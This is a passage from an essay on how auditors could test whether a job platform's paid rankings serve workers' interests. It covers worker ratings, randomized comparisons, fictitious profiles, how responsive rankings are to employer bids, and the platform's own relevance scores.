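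The simplest method is to ask workers. The French trials showed that workers' stated preferences are incomplete, but workers in those trials also rated real vacancies. An auditor could ask workers to rate a mix of jobs the platform showed them and jobs it left out, without telling them which were which or who had paid. If they consistently preferred the jobs it left out, the platform would struggle to argue that its ranking served them. Their ratings could still be wrong about things an advert doesn't reveal, such as a bad manager.

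Asking workers again six months later would capture some of those things. But people get used to their jobs, and a worker can't compare the job she took with one she never had. The fairest comparison is between randomly assigned groups who saw different rankings, and it should cover everyone in each group, including people still looking for work. If the group that saw fewer paid listings is more satisfied on average, the auditor doesn't need to know what was best for any one worker.

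Auditors who use fictitious profiles largely avoid the problem of not knowing what a worker wants, because they decide it themselves. If they specify that an invented worker wants to avoid night shifts, a night job is clearly a bad match for her. Real workers may want different things, but auditors can reduce this uncertainty by basing the profiles on surveys of job seekers.

Other tests measure only whether the system has changed. Suppose that last year doubling an employer's bid moved a job up two places on average, and this year it moves the same job up five. We can conclude that the ranking has become more responsive to money without agreeing on what is good for care assistants. This doesn't by itself prove that workers are worse off. But if the jobs that moved up also do worse on pay, distance and workers' own ratings, workers probably are worse off, because otherwise all of those measures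 would have to be wrong in the same direction.

Platforms also estimate workers' interests, as LinkedIn does with the relevance score in its auction. A company that relies on such a score can hardly argue that nobody can estimate what workers want. An auditor could use the platform's own figures to report how much relevance each page loses because of the bids. In the auction example, putting the night job first lowers the relevance of the care assistant's top result by 0.5 units. If the score was trained on data from pages full of paid night work, that figure will be too low.
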